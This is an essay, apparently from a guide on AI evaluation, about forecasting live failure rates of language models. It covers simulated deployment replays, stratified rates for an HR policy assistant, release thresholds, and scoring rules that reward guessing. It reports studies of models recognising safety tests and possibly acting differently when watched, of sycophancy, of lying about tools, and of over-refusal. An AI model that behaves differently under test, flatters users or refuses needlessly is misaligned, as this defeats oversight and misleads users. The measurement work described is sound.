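Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 the same question about its own transcripts. It classed 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Its judgements seemed to rest on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. A separate monitor searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written before replying for explicit remarks about being in a safety test. It found them in 26.8% of runs designed to detect scheming, 0.018% of real conversations and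 0.007% of replayed ones. A commenter in a forum thread on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that real conversations score higher than replayed ones because tool errors make the model suspicious, and replays without simulated tools have fewer of these errors.

In that comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas in a real forecast a new model continues an old model's. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in how test-like a conversation looked was explained by which model had written it, with Claude's conversations looking most like real use. The difference remained when they tried an earlier version of OpenAI's replay idea, regenerating up to the last nine messages. The 5.1% figure may therefore not hold for a new model, although these results don't show that models recognise replays as tests.

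A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing models' awareness of a test changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. It also cites a study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on their answers. But a model's remarks may not reveal everything it has detected. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguished internally between tests and real use. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

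A question about hotel limits gives a model little reason to suspect a test, but the policy assistant's builder can check by mixing 100 test transcripts with 100 live ones and asking the underlying model which are tests. If the model can tell them apart, the builder looks for the cue, which might be that every test question is a complete sentence. The builder then rewrites the questions without the cue and reruns them to see whether the cue affected the failure rate.

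### Agents and public conversations

Replaying an agent's work is harder because each step depends on files and services that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. That model had access to the original session and read-only access to network services. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from that time and look up past tool responses.

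A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared one real and one simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the imitator had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, its failure rates were close to the real ones. The study also forecasts rates for GPT-5.5 but gives no live rates to check them against.

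Outsiders don't have OpenAI's traffic, so the team tried the method on WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using WildChat, the team identified the better of two models in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. They ranked the models within each category by WildChat rate and by live rate, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as most outsiders would have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0. They also report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents than for the others. That ratio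 is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6, since those six make up most of the misalignment categories, but old chat logs are probably a poor guide to how agents behave.

Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to o3, another OpenAI model, barely changed the models' ranking, but o3 could have the same bias.

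### Rates, rankings and directions

A builder might claim that a probe predicts the live rate, ranks versions correctly, or just shows whether a change makes the failure more or less common. OpenAI's results show that a probe can support one of these claims and fail another. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, simulated harassment rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000 replies, and the live rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The forecast had the right direction but was little more than half the live rate. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, simulated sexual content fell from 100.3 to 92.1, while the live rate rose from 88.7 to 110.2. The live rate was only 1.2 times the forecast, but the forecast had the wrong direction.

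| Claim about live use | What the builder has to compare |
|---|---|
| The new version will fail on 30% of questions in this cell. | A forecast and a live rate for the same cell, graded by the same rule, over several releases to learn the usual size of the error |
| Version C fails less often than A or B. | Probe rates and live rates for several versions, with live rates precise enough to separate them |
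| This change reduces the failure. | The change in the probe's rate and the change in the live rate, for several past changes of a similar kind |

A single release can show that a forecast was badly wrong, but one good forecast may be luck. Correct predictions of direction may also be luck, since random guessing would get two out of two right a quarter of the time, though five out of five only 3% of the time.

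Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and live rates, but this is not enough to establish all three claims because it pools every category. Some behaviours are far more common than others in any model. GPT-5.4, for example, lied about tools 45 times as often as it produced extremist content. A method could capture that difference and still fail to distinguish two versions of a model.

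According to *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (Schultzberg, 2026), a company needs a record of how each past change affected the test and users before it can release changes without a live experiment. Close agreement between the grader and people isn't enough, and neither is a correct ranking of unrelated models. The next change also has to be of the same kind as those in the record. For the policy assistant, a record of changes to the model's instructions might be little help in predicting the effect of a new search model.

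Schultzberg tried this on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Changes in that rating explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, although both the ratings and the clicks were measured fairly precisely. The weak relationship is not very surprising, because clarity and clicks are different things. The probe's count of unsupported answers is much closer to the live count of the same failure, but its relationship to rejected expense claims could be just as weak and needs its own evidence.

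The live comparison also has to separate the effect of an update from other changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the typical failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. If the policy assistant's failure rate falls after a January update, the cause might be that fewer people travel then. Randomly giving half the staff the old version and half the new one for the same fortnight rules out that explanation.

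### Forecasting live rates for the policy assistant

The builder can't forecast behaviour in deployment from the 100 near misses, because they all fall in the worst cell. Instead, the builder reruns the 1,000 random questions from the four-cell table on the new version and counts the confabulations in each cell. Before release, the builder records each cell's confabulation rate and share of questions, the similarity threshold and the exact grader version, and gives a dated copy to a colleague. (All figures for the assistant are illustrative.)

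After release, the builder draws random live questions from above and below the 0.75 threshold, and people label the retrieved text until each cell has enough questions. The logs have to include the passages as the assistant received them, since the collection may have changed by the time anyone reads the reply. For the same reason, the builder checks each answer against the policy in force on the day it was given. The builder uses the same grader and the same rulings on borderline replies as before.

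| Cell | Forecast share of questions | Live share | Forecast rate | Live rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, sufficient text | 63% | 52% | 1.9% | 2.0% (5 of 250) |
| High confidence, insufficient text | 7% | 14% | 30% | 48% (48 of 100) |
| Low confidence, sufficient text | 9% | 8% | 3.3% | 3% (3 of 100) |
| Low confidence, insufficient text | 21% | 26% | 15% | 16% (16 of 100) |

Weighting each cell's failure rate by its live share gives an overall live rate of 12.2%, compared with a forecast of 6.8%. Dividing the 72 failures by the 550 questions would overstate the rate, because the builder sampled the worst cell more heavily than it occurs.

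Three cells match their forecasts closely. In the worst cell, the live rate is 18 points higher than forecast, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 32 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

The builder first works out how much of the overall gap comes from a changed mix of questions. Weighting the forecast rates by the live shares gives an overall failure rate of 9.4%, so the new mix accounts for 2.6 of the 5.4 points. The assistant's higher failure rate within the cells accounts for nearly all the rest. If every cell had matched its forecast, only the shares would have needed updating. A doubling of the worst cell's share is still worth investigating, since it may mean staff have begun asking about a subject the documents don't cover.

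The builder checks the grader next. Its provider may have updated the underlying model, so the builder runs the stored test replies through it again. If the forecast rate for the worst cell changes from 30% to 45% on identical replies, the grader has drifted. A stable grader can still be less accurate on live replies, which may be longer or messier, so a person also labels replies from both sets without knowing which set each came from.

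If the human labels confirm the gap, the builder uses OpenAI's check and replays the 100 live questions from the worst cell through the new version in the test setup, with the same passages staff got. If about 48% fail again, the test setup is sound and the live questions are harder than the old ones, even within the same cell, so the builder should add questions like them to the test. If only about 30% fail, something in the live system is missing from the test.

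Here 31 of the 100 fail when the builder replays only the employee's last message, and 46 fail when the builder includes the earlier conversation. The missing history explains most of the gap, probably because, as the transcripts show, the assistant has often just correctly quoted the £120 domestic limit and then applies it to a follow-up question about trips abroad. The original test couldn't have caught this, so the next forecast has to replay whole conversations.

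If the history had made no difference, the builder would have compared the live instructions, model settings and software with those in the test, changing one at a time. It would be plausible that the model had recognised the test only if none of these changes explained why it behaved differently in deployment, and if it could tell test transcripts from live ones.

A probe that passes one comparison can still become unreliable later. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the same checks before release and in production, and investigating when the results differ. Schultzberg warns that a company that releases changes based on test results alone stops collecting evidence that the test still works, and suggests running live experiments on a random sample of those releases. The policy assistant's builder can grade a small random sample from each cell every month.

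### Failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare to measure with a live sample of any practical size. Even with no failures in n random questions, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The audit of GPT-5.4's live traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations. That rules out only kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000, assuming the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times.

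A builder can often measure how common the dangerous situation is, even when the failure is never observed. Suppose HR most fears that the assistant will invent a rule about reporting a workplace injury. In the logs, one question in 1,000 is about injuries. The builder writes 300 varied injury questions, each supplied with too little text to answer it, and the assistant invents no rule in any of them, so its failure rate on such questions is probably below 1%. Multiplying the two rates puts this failure below about 1 in 100,000 live questions. A builder who sampled live questions at random would need about 300,000 without a failure to support the same limit.

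This works only if the written questions resemble those that injured employees ask. Williams and colleagues suggest a related approach for future work, in which testers oversample real conversations that are more likely to cause the failure and then correct for the oversampling. Neither approach helps with failures that arise in situations nobody has thought of, or that only a new feature makes possible. For those, OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing, which can show that a failure is possible but not how often staff or users will encounter it.

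## Reading a conditional rate beside an aggregate score

The policy assistant's builder now has a failure rate for each cell and an overall rate for all questions. A weighted sum connects them:

overall rate = Σ (cell's share of questions × cell's failure rate)

For the four-cell table, this gives 0.63 × 2.1% + 0.07 × 50% + 0.09 × 3.3% + 0.21 × 20% = 9.3%. (All figures for the assistant are illustrative.) The worst cell contributes only 3.5 of those 9.3 points because only 7% of questions fall in it.

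### Two assistants with the same overall rate

Call this assistant A. Suppose another assistant, B, gets the same 1,000 questions and the same retrieved text. The table counts confabulations.

| Cell | Share of questions | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, sufficient text | 63% | 13 (2.1%) | 57 (9.0%) |
| High confidence, insufficient text | 7% | 35 (50%) | 7 (10%) |
| Low confidence, sufficient text | 9% | 3 (3.3%) | 8 (8.9%) |
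| Low confidence, insufficient text | 21% | 42 (20%) | 21 (10%) |
| All questions | 100% | 93 (9.3%) | 93 (9.3%) |

A and B have the same overall failure rate, but A's rate depends heavily on the retrieved text, while B fails about equally often everywhere. Suppose the company opens an office abroad before HR has written the policies for it. Questions with high confidence and insufficient text rise from 7% to 20% of the total, and those with high confidence and sufficient text fall from 63% to 50%. A's overall rate rises to 15.5%, and B's only to 9.4%. Each percentage point of high-confidence questions that moves from sufficient to insufficient text adds about 0.48 points to A's rate and 0.01 to B's.

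A change in the mix can even hide an improvement. If an update cut A's failure rate by a tenth in every cell just as the new office opened, the overall rate would still rise from 9.3% to about 14%. Someone who tracked only the overall rate would probably conclude that the update had made A worse.

The worst cell alone is also a poor basis for choosing between the two. A's rate there is 50% and B's is 10%, but with the present mix of questions, A gives staff no more false policies than B does. Among questions with a "strong match" label, A confabulates on 6.9% and B on 9.1%, so an employee who trusts only that label is currently safer with A. A may also be easier to improve because its failures are concentrated. Halving the rate in the worst cell would lower A's overall rate to 7.6%, but B's only to about 9%.

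### Reweighting a test set

A test set usually has a different mix from live traffic, because the builder collects extra questions for the rare cells. Suppose the builder tests A on 100 questions from each cell and counts 2, 50, 3 and 20 confabulations, in the order of the table. Dividing the total of 75 by 400 gives 18.8%, about twice the rate staff experience. With the live shares, the formula gives 9.2%.

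Some statistical software needs a weight for each question instead. That weight is the cell's live share divided by its test share, which is 0.28 for the worst cell (7% / 25%) and 2.52 for the largest one (63% / 25%).

If the shares are known, the variance of the weighted rate is:

Σ share² × p(1 − p) / n

Here p is the failure rate in a cell and n is the number of test questions in it. The overall estimate in the example is 9.2%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. A random sample of 400 questions would have a margin of about 2.8 points and include only about 28 questions from the worst cell, so oversampling did not make the overall estimate less precise. Nearly half of the remaining variance comes from the largest cell, even though A rarely fails there, because the formula multiplies any error in that cell's rate by 63%.

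The reweighted figure is only as accurate as the shares, which have to come from a random sample of recent traffic. The extra questions also have to resemble the live questions in their cell. If the builder fills the worst cell with travel questions, changing the cell's weight won't correct for the missing questions about pensions.

### Sycophancy by topic

The topic with the highest failure rate may not have the most failures. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyses about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude, the company's chatbot, what to do in their own lives. A Claude model used as an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

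Relationships made up 12% of the conversations and account for about 3 of the 9 percentage points of the overall rate. No other topic had as many sycophantic conversations. Spirituality had fewer despite a rate of 38%, so it must have made up less than 8% of all conversations. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because it had the most cases. That choice helps the most people, although anyone who asked about spirituality was more likely to get a sycophantic reply.

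The weighted sum is also a quick way to check whether published figures are consistent. Anthropic reports sycophancy in 18% of the conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and in 15% on average across the other topics. Those shares imply an overall rate of a little over 10%, but the reported overall rate is 9%. Rounding explains part of the difference. The rest might be because the 15% is an unweighted average across topics of different sizes.

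### Three commercial RAG products

*Why RAGs Hallucinate*, an August 2026 comparison of three commercial RAG products, shows accuracy and a conditional rate leading to opposite conclusions. The researchers took 1,000 short factual questions from a public benchmark and collected one web document for each. They found that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer, and kept those questions to test whether each product would decline to answer them. They loaded the same documents into all three products and asked every question three times. Three language models from different companies graded the answers without being told which product produced each one.

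The table adds two columns that follow from the study's counts.

| Product | Correct, all questions | Answered, 18 uncovered questions | Answered falsely, same 18 | Abstained, 982 covered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 98.1% (53 of 54) | 37% (20 of 54) | Under 0.2% |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 22.2% (12 of 54) | 11% (6 of 54) | About 2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 6% (3 of 54) | About 10% |

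Gemini, the most accurate product, also answered nearly every question its documents didn't cover. Those questions make up 1.8% of the test, so they could lower accuracy by at most 1.8 points. Gemini answered 53 of them and got 33 right, which added 1.1 points to its accuracy. OpenAI's six right answers added 0.2 points. Nearly half of Gemini's two-point lead over OpenAI therefore comes from questions Gemini should have declined.

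*Why RAGs Hallucinate* counts every answer to an uncovered question as a violation, much as the policy probe counts unsupported answers. Counting only false answers leaves the products in the same order but lowers Gemini's rate from 98% to 37%. The questions concerned public facts, which a model may remember from training. The researchers expect that answering uncovered questions would produce more false answers on private documents, which a model can't remember from training, but they didn't test that.

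The comparison calls for caution, partly because the researchers all work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products. They have published the replies and the graders' votes, so others can check the results. The products were also tested under different conditions. The Gemini and OpenAI products received an instruction to rely on the documents, with suggested wording for declining, but CustomGPT.ai's product never received that wording. This should have made it decline less often, so it doesn't explain the product's low rate. Google's product also ran on a Flash model because the researchers' account had too low a daily limit for the Pro version.

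The printed intervals are also too narrow. The study gives 9% to 29% for CustomGPT.ai's 16.7%, which treats the 54 attempts as independent. But the number of violations changed by at most one between repeats, so the result is closer to 3 of 18 questions, with an interval of about 6% to 39%. OpenAI's result amounts to 4 of 18, so the study can't rank those two products, as its researchers acknowledge. Calculated the same way, Gemini's interval starts at about 80%, so the gap between Gemini and the others is real.

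The last column of the table depends on what the collection contained, not on what the search returned, so it is not quite an over-refusal rate. CustomGPT.ai's product abstained 289 times on covered questions. In 258 of those cases the search had returned no sources, so abstaining was the right reply. The other 31 cases had sources attached, but someone would have to read them to see whether they contained the answer.

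On covered questions, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers and all of Gemini's came with retrieved sources, much as in the policy assistant's worst cell.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Gemini's extra 1.1 points reflect a wider problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that most tests reward models for guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Since p is always above zero, guessing is the better strategy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, where even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

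Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but it also gave more than three times as many false answers. When both models were told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, which shows that o4-mini's higher accuracy had come from guessing more often.

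A penalty for wrong answers removes this advantage. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, the average score from answering is:

p − k(1 − p)

The expected score from answering is zero or more only when p, the chance of being right, is at least k/(k + 1). To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer only if it is at least 50% likely to be right when k is 1, 80% when k is 4, and 90% when k is 9. With k = 1, GPT-5-mini's ordinary results come to −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini's to −56.2, both below the zero they would have scored by abstaining every time.

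*Why RAGs Hallucinate* sets k at 4 and also counts any answer to an uncovered question as wrong. OpenAI's product then scores 0.862, Gemini 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai 0.767. Even under a rule designed to penalize ungrounded answers, the product that answered 98% of the uncovered questions outscores the one that answered 17%. The penalty score is still an average, and the 18 uncovered questions make up only 1.8% of it, so CustomGPT.ai's many abstentions on covered questions affect its score more. A builder who wants to know how a product behaves when its documents lack an answer still has to look at the results for uncovered questions separately.

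The test designer also has to choose the penalty, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that any fixed penalty represents just one trade-off between answering and abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust. When they tried this with four leading models, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

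Other experiments found less adjustment. The models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) answered almost everything even when the penalties made frequent abstention the best strategy. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models and separated the effect of the stated threshold from the effect of the wording. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. A model that abstains often may therefore be reacting to the wording rather than weighing its chance of being right. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions follow the threshold, and which questions it answers.

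The policy assistant's builder can avoid this by applying the penalty afterwards, without telling the assistant about it, as in the RAG study. The result then describes the assistant that staff use.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the main tests need to change, because another hallucination test will be outweighed by all the scores that reward guessing. This seems to count against failure-mode probes. They reviewed ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards use and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and very little at that. The first version of their argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), contrasts hallucination with a model's habit of beginning too many replies with "Certainly", which one small test can fix because dropping the word hardly affects any other score.

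Their experiment with the four leading models shows that a fix for hallucination can lower accuracy. They had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell for every model, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer competing on accuracy therefore has a reason not to adopt such a fix, whatever a separate probe shows. This objection is weaker for a company testing its own assistant, which can block a release over the result of one probe, however good the average score is. But the company has to decide to do so in advance, because the fix will probably make some other score worse.

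### What aggregate scores do better

A probe covers only a narrow set of cases. The policy probe's condition applies to 7% of questions, and a builder who read only that result would not notice that B confabulates four times as often as A on the most common kind of question. An aggregate draws on many kinds of task. Kearns found that models that scored high on one question set tended to score high on others, so a good average is some evidence of how a model would do on subjects that nobody tested.

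Averages are also more stable than the rates for single cells. A's overall rate of 9.3% has a 95% interval of about 7.7% to 11.3%, compared with 39% to 61% for its worst cell. In the RAG study, OpenAI's product was right on 98.0% of the questions it answered, with an interval one point wide, but the interval for its uncovered questions ran from 13% to 35%, even though the study's method gives narrow intervals. A team that compares versions every week can follow the overall rate closely, but most weekly changes in a small cell's rate are noise.

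Public benchmarks also make it easier to compare models, because anyone can run one on any model and get a comparable score. The policy probe depends on one company's documents, search model and similarity threshold, so a rate of 50% at another company would come from different questions. It makes sense to use public scores to choose a few candidate models and then run the probe on those.

Perhaps the best argument for averages is that they can reflect failures nobody has identified. Suppose an update makes the assistant misread tables in which one limit applies to several countries. The builder has no probe for this, but overall accuracy would fall if the test included enough such tables. If each version answered a different set of 1,000 questions, accuracy would have to fall by nearly 4 percentage points for the builder to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A smaller drop would usually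 be enough if both versions answered the same questions. The builder would then have to read transcripts to find out what had gone wrong.

This fails when the unnamed problem raises the score, as sycophancy may have done in OpenAI's A/B test. Some hands-on testing is therefore worth keeping too.

### Pairing each rate with over-refusal

The builder reports the over-refusal rate beside the probe's rate, so that an assistant can't pass just by declining to answer. To compare the two, the builder has to multiply each rate by the share of questions it covers.

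When the assistant had to quote its evidence or decline to answer, its rate of unsupported answers fell by 44 percentage points on the near misses, and its rate of supported answers fell by 9 points when the right page was present. Near misses make up 7% of live questions, while questions with high confidence and sufficient text make up 63%. In every 100 live questions, this requirement would therefore prevent about 3.1 unsupported answers and lose about 5.7 supported ones.

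The company would therefore lose nearly two good answers for each invented policy it prevented. That may well be worthwhile, because an employee who gets no answer can ask HR, while one who gets a false answer may book the wrong hotel. The calculation also leaves out questions with weak matches, where the stricter instruction would probably prevent more failures. If the company had decided beforehand that an invented policy was as bad as four lost answers, it would choose the stricter version.

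*CalibraRL* (2026) suggests an easy way to look for over-refusal when nobody has labelled the text. It took questions that a model had answered with "I don't know" and checked how often the model's other replies to the same question were correct. If most were, the abstention was probably unnecessary. This check can't detect over-refusal on questions the model declines every time, and those could include the worst cases.

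### Setting release thresholds beforehand

It is hard to be strict about a limit after seeing that a promising version has just missed it. The RAG study shows how much a late choice can matter. Gemini's product ranks second of the three at a penalty of 4 and last at a penalty of 9, and the study's figures put the crossing point at about 5.6. Anyone free to pick the penalty afterwards could put either Gemini or CustomGPT.ai in second place. (The researchers' main results use 4, which puts their own product last.)

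For the policy assistant, the builder might propose that no version goes live if it gives unsupported answers to more than 30% of questions in the worst cell. The written rule also has to specify how to handle uncertainty, because the choice greatly changes the standard. With 70 questions, if the whole 95% interval must lie below 30%, the assistant can fail on at most 13 questions (19%). If the rule blocks a release only when the whole interval lies above 30%, a version that fails on 28 questions (40%) will pass.

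The strict version of the rule gives the team a reason to test more. With 300 questions, the assistant could fail on 74, or 25%, and still satisfy the rule. When a failure costs staff money, it seems fair to make the team proposing the release collect the extra evidence.

If only one number has a limit, a team can meet it by making another number worse, so the builder sets several limits together. One limit applies to unsupported answers in the worst cell, another to over-refusal when the right page is present, and a third to the overall confabulation rate. The builder also specifies who can grant an exception and requires that person to write down the reason. Otherwise, the team could disregard a bad probe result because the average is good, and leave no record of why.

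### Training on the probe

Once a probe can block a release, people will try to improve the assistant's score on it. The most obvious mistake is to put the probe's questions into the training data, because the assistant can then learn the right replies to those questions without getting better at recognising insufficient text.

Overfitting can also happen when nobody trains on the questions. Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of the assistant's instructions, all with a true failure rate of 40%, and keeps the one that fails least often on the 100 near misses. If the results were independent, that version would have a measured failure rate of about 31% by luck alone. The developer would report a 9-point improvement even though no version was better than the others. Running only the chosen version on the held-out sets would give a fair estimate of its failure rate.

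Training can also tie a behaviour to the wording of the test. Moon trained an open model, OLMo 3 7B, to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold, using examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. Afterwards it answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%, where it should have answered at least as many. At 75% it answered 1%, which might have looked like caution. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered 93% to 94%, a change that a test with fixed wording would not have shown.

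Developers still need training data, and it is better to use examples of the same failure from a different source. Anthropic studied how users push back in real conversations about relationships and built synthetic training conversations from those patterns. It then tested new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and a lower rate on other topics too. Improvement beyond the trained topic is a good sign that a model hasn't just memorised the examples. However, much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the training data caused the drop. Testing on conversations where older models failed also tends to overstate a new model's improvement.

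The policy assistant's builder could do the same by giving developers near misses from mock policies for an invented company and keeping the real near misses out of training. If the rate falls on both the mock and real policies, and the assistant also invents fewer policies about things like the "Halden card", it has probably learned something general.

### Renewing or retiring a probe

When a probe's questions go stale, replacing them all at once makes new rates hard to compare with earlier ones, because a change could come from either the assistant or the questions. The builder should run the old and new sets on the same version of the assistant before switching.

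Suppose the current version fails on 20% of the old near misses and 32% of the new ones. The new questions might be harder, or the developers might have overfitted the assistant to the old ones. Testing a version of the assistant from before anyone saw the old questions can help show which. If that version's failure rate is also about 12 points higher on the new set, the new questions are harder. If it fails equally often on both sets, the developers have probably been tuning the assistant to the old one.

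Some probes should be retired. The company might add a step that checks whether the retrieved text is sufficient and withholds an answer if it isn't. The system would then seldom reply when the text is insufficient, and a probe for mistakes by the checking step would be more useful. A probe also stops being worth running in full when several releases in a row have had almost no failures and the monthly samples of live questions show the same, because every full run takes hours of human labelling that could go towards a failure that still happens.

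Even then, the builder can keep a small set to detect the failure if it returns. With 30 near misses, a return to a 50% failure rate would almost certainly show up, and a rise to 10% would produce at least one failure 96% of the time.
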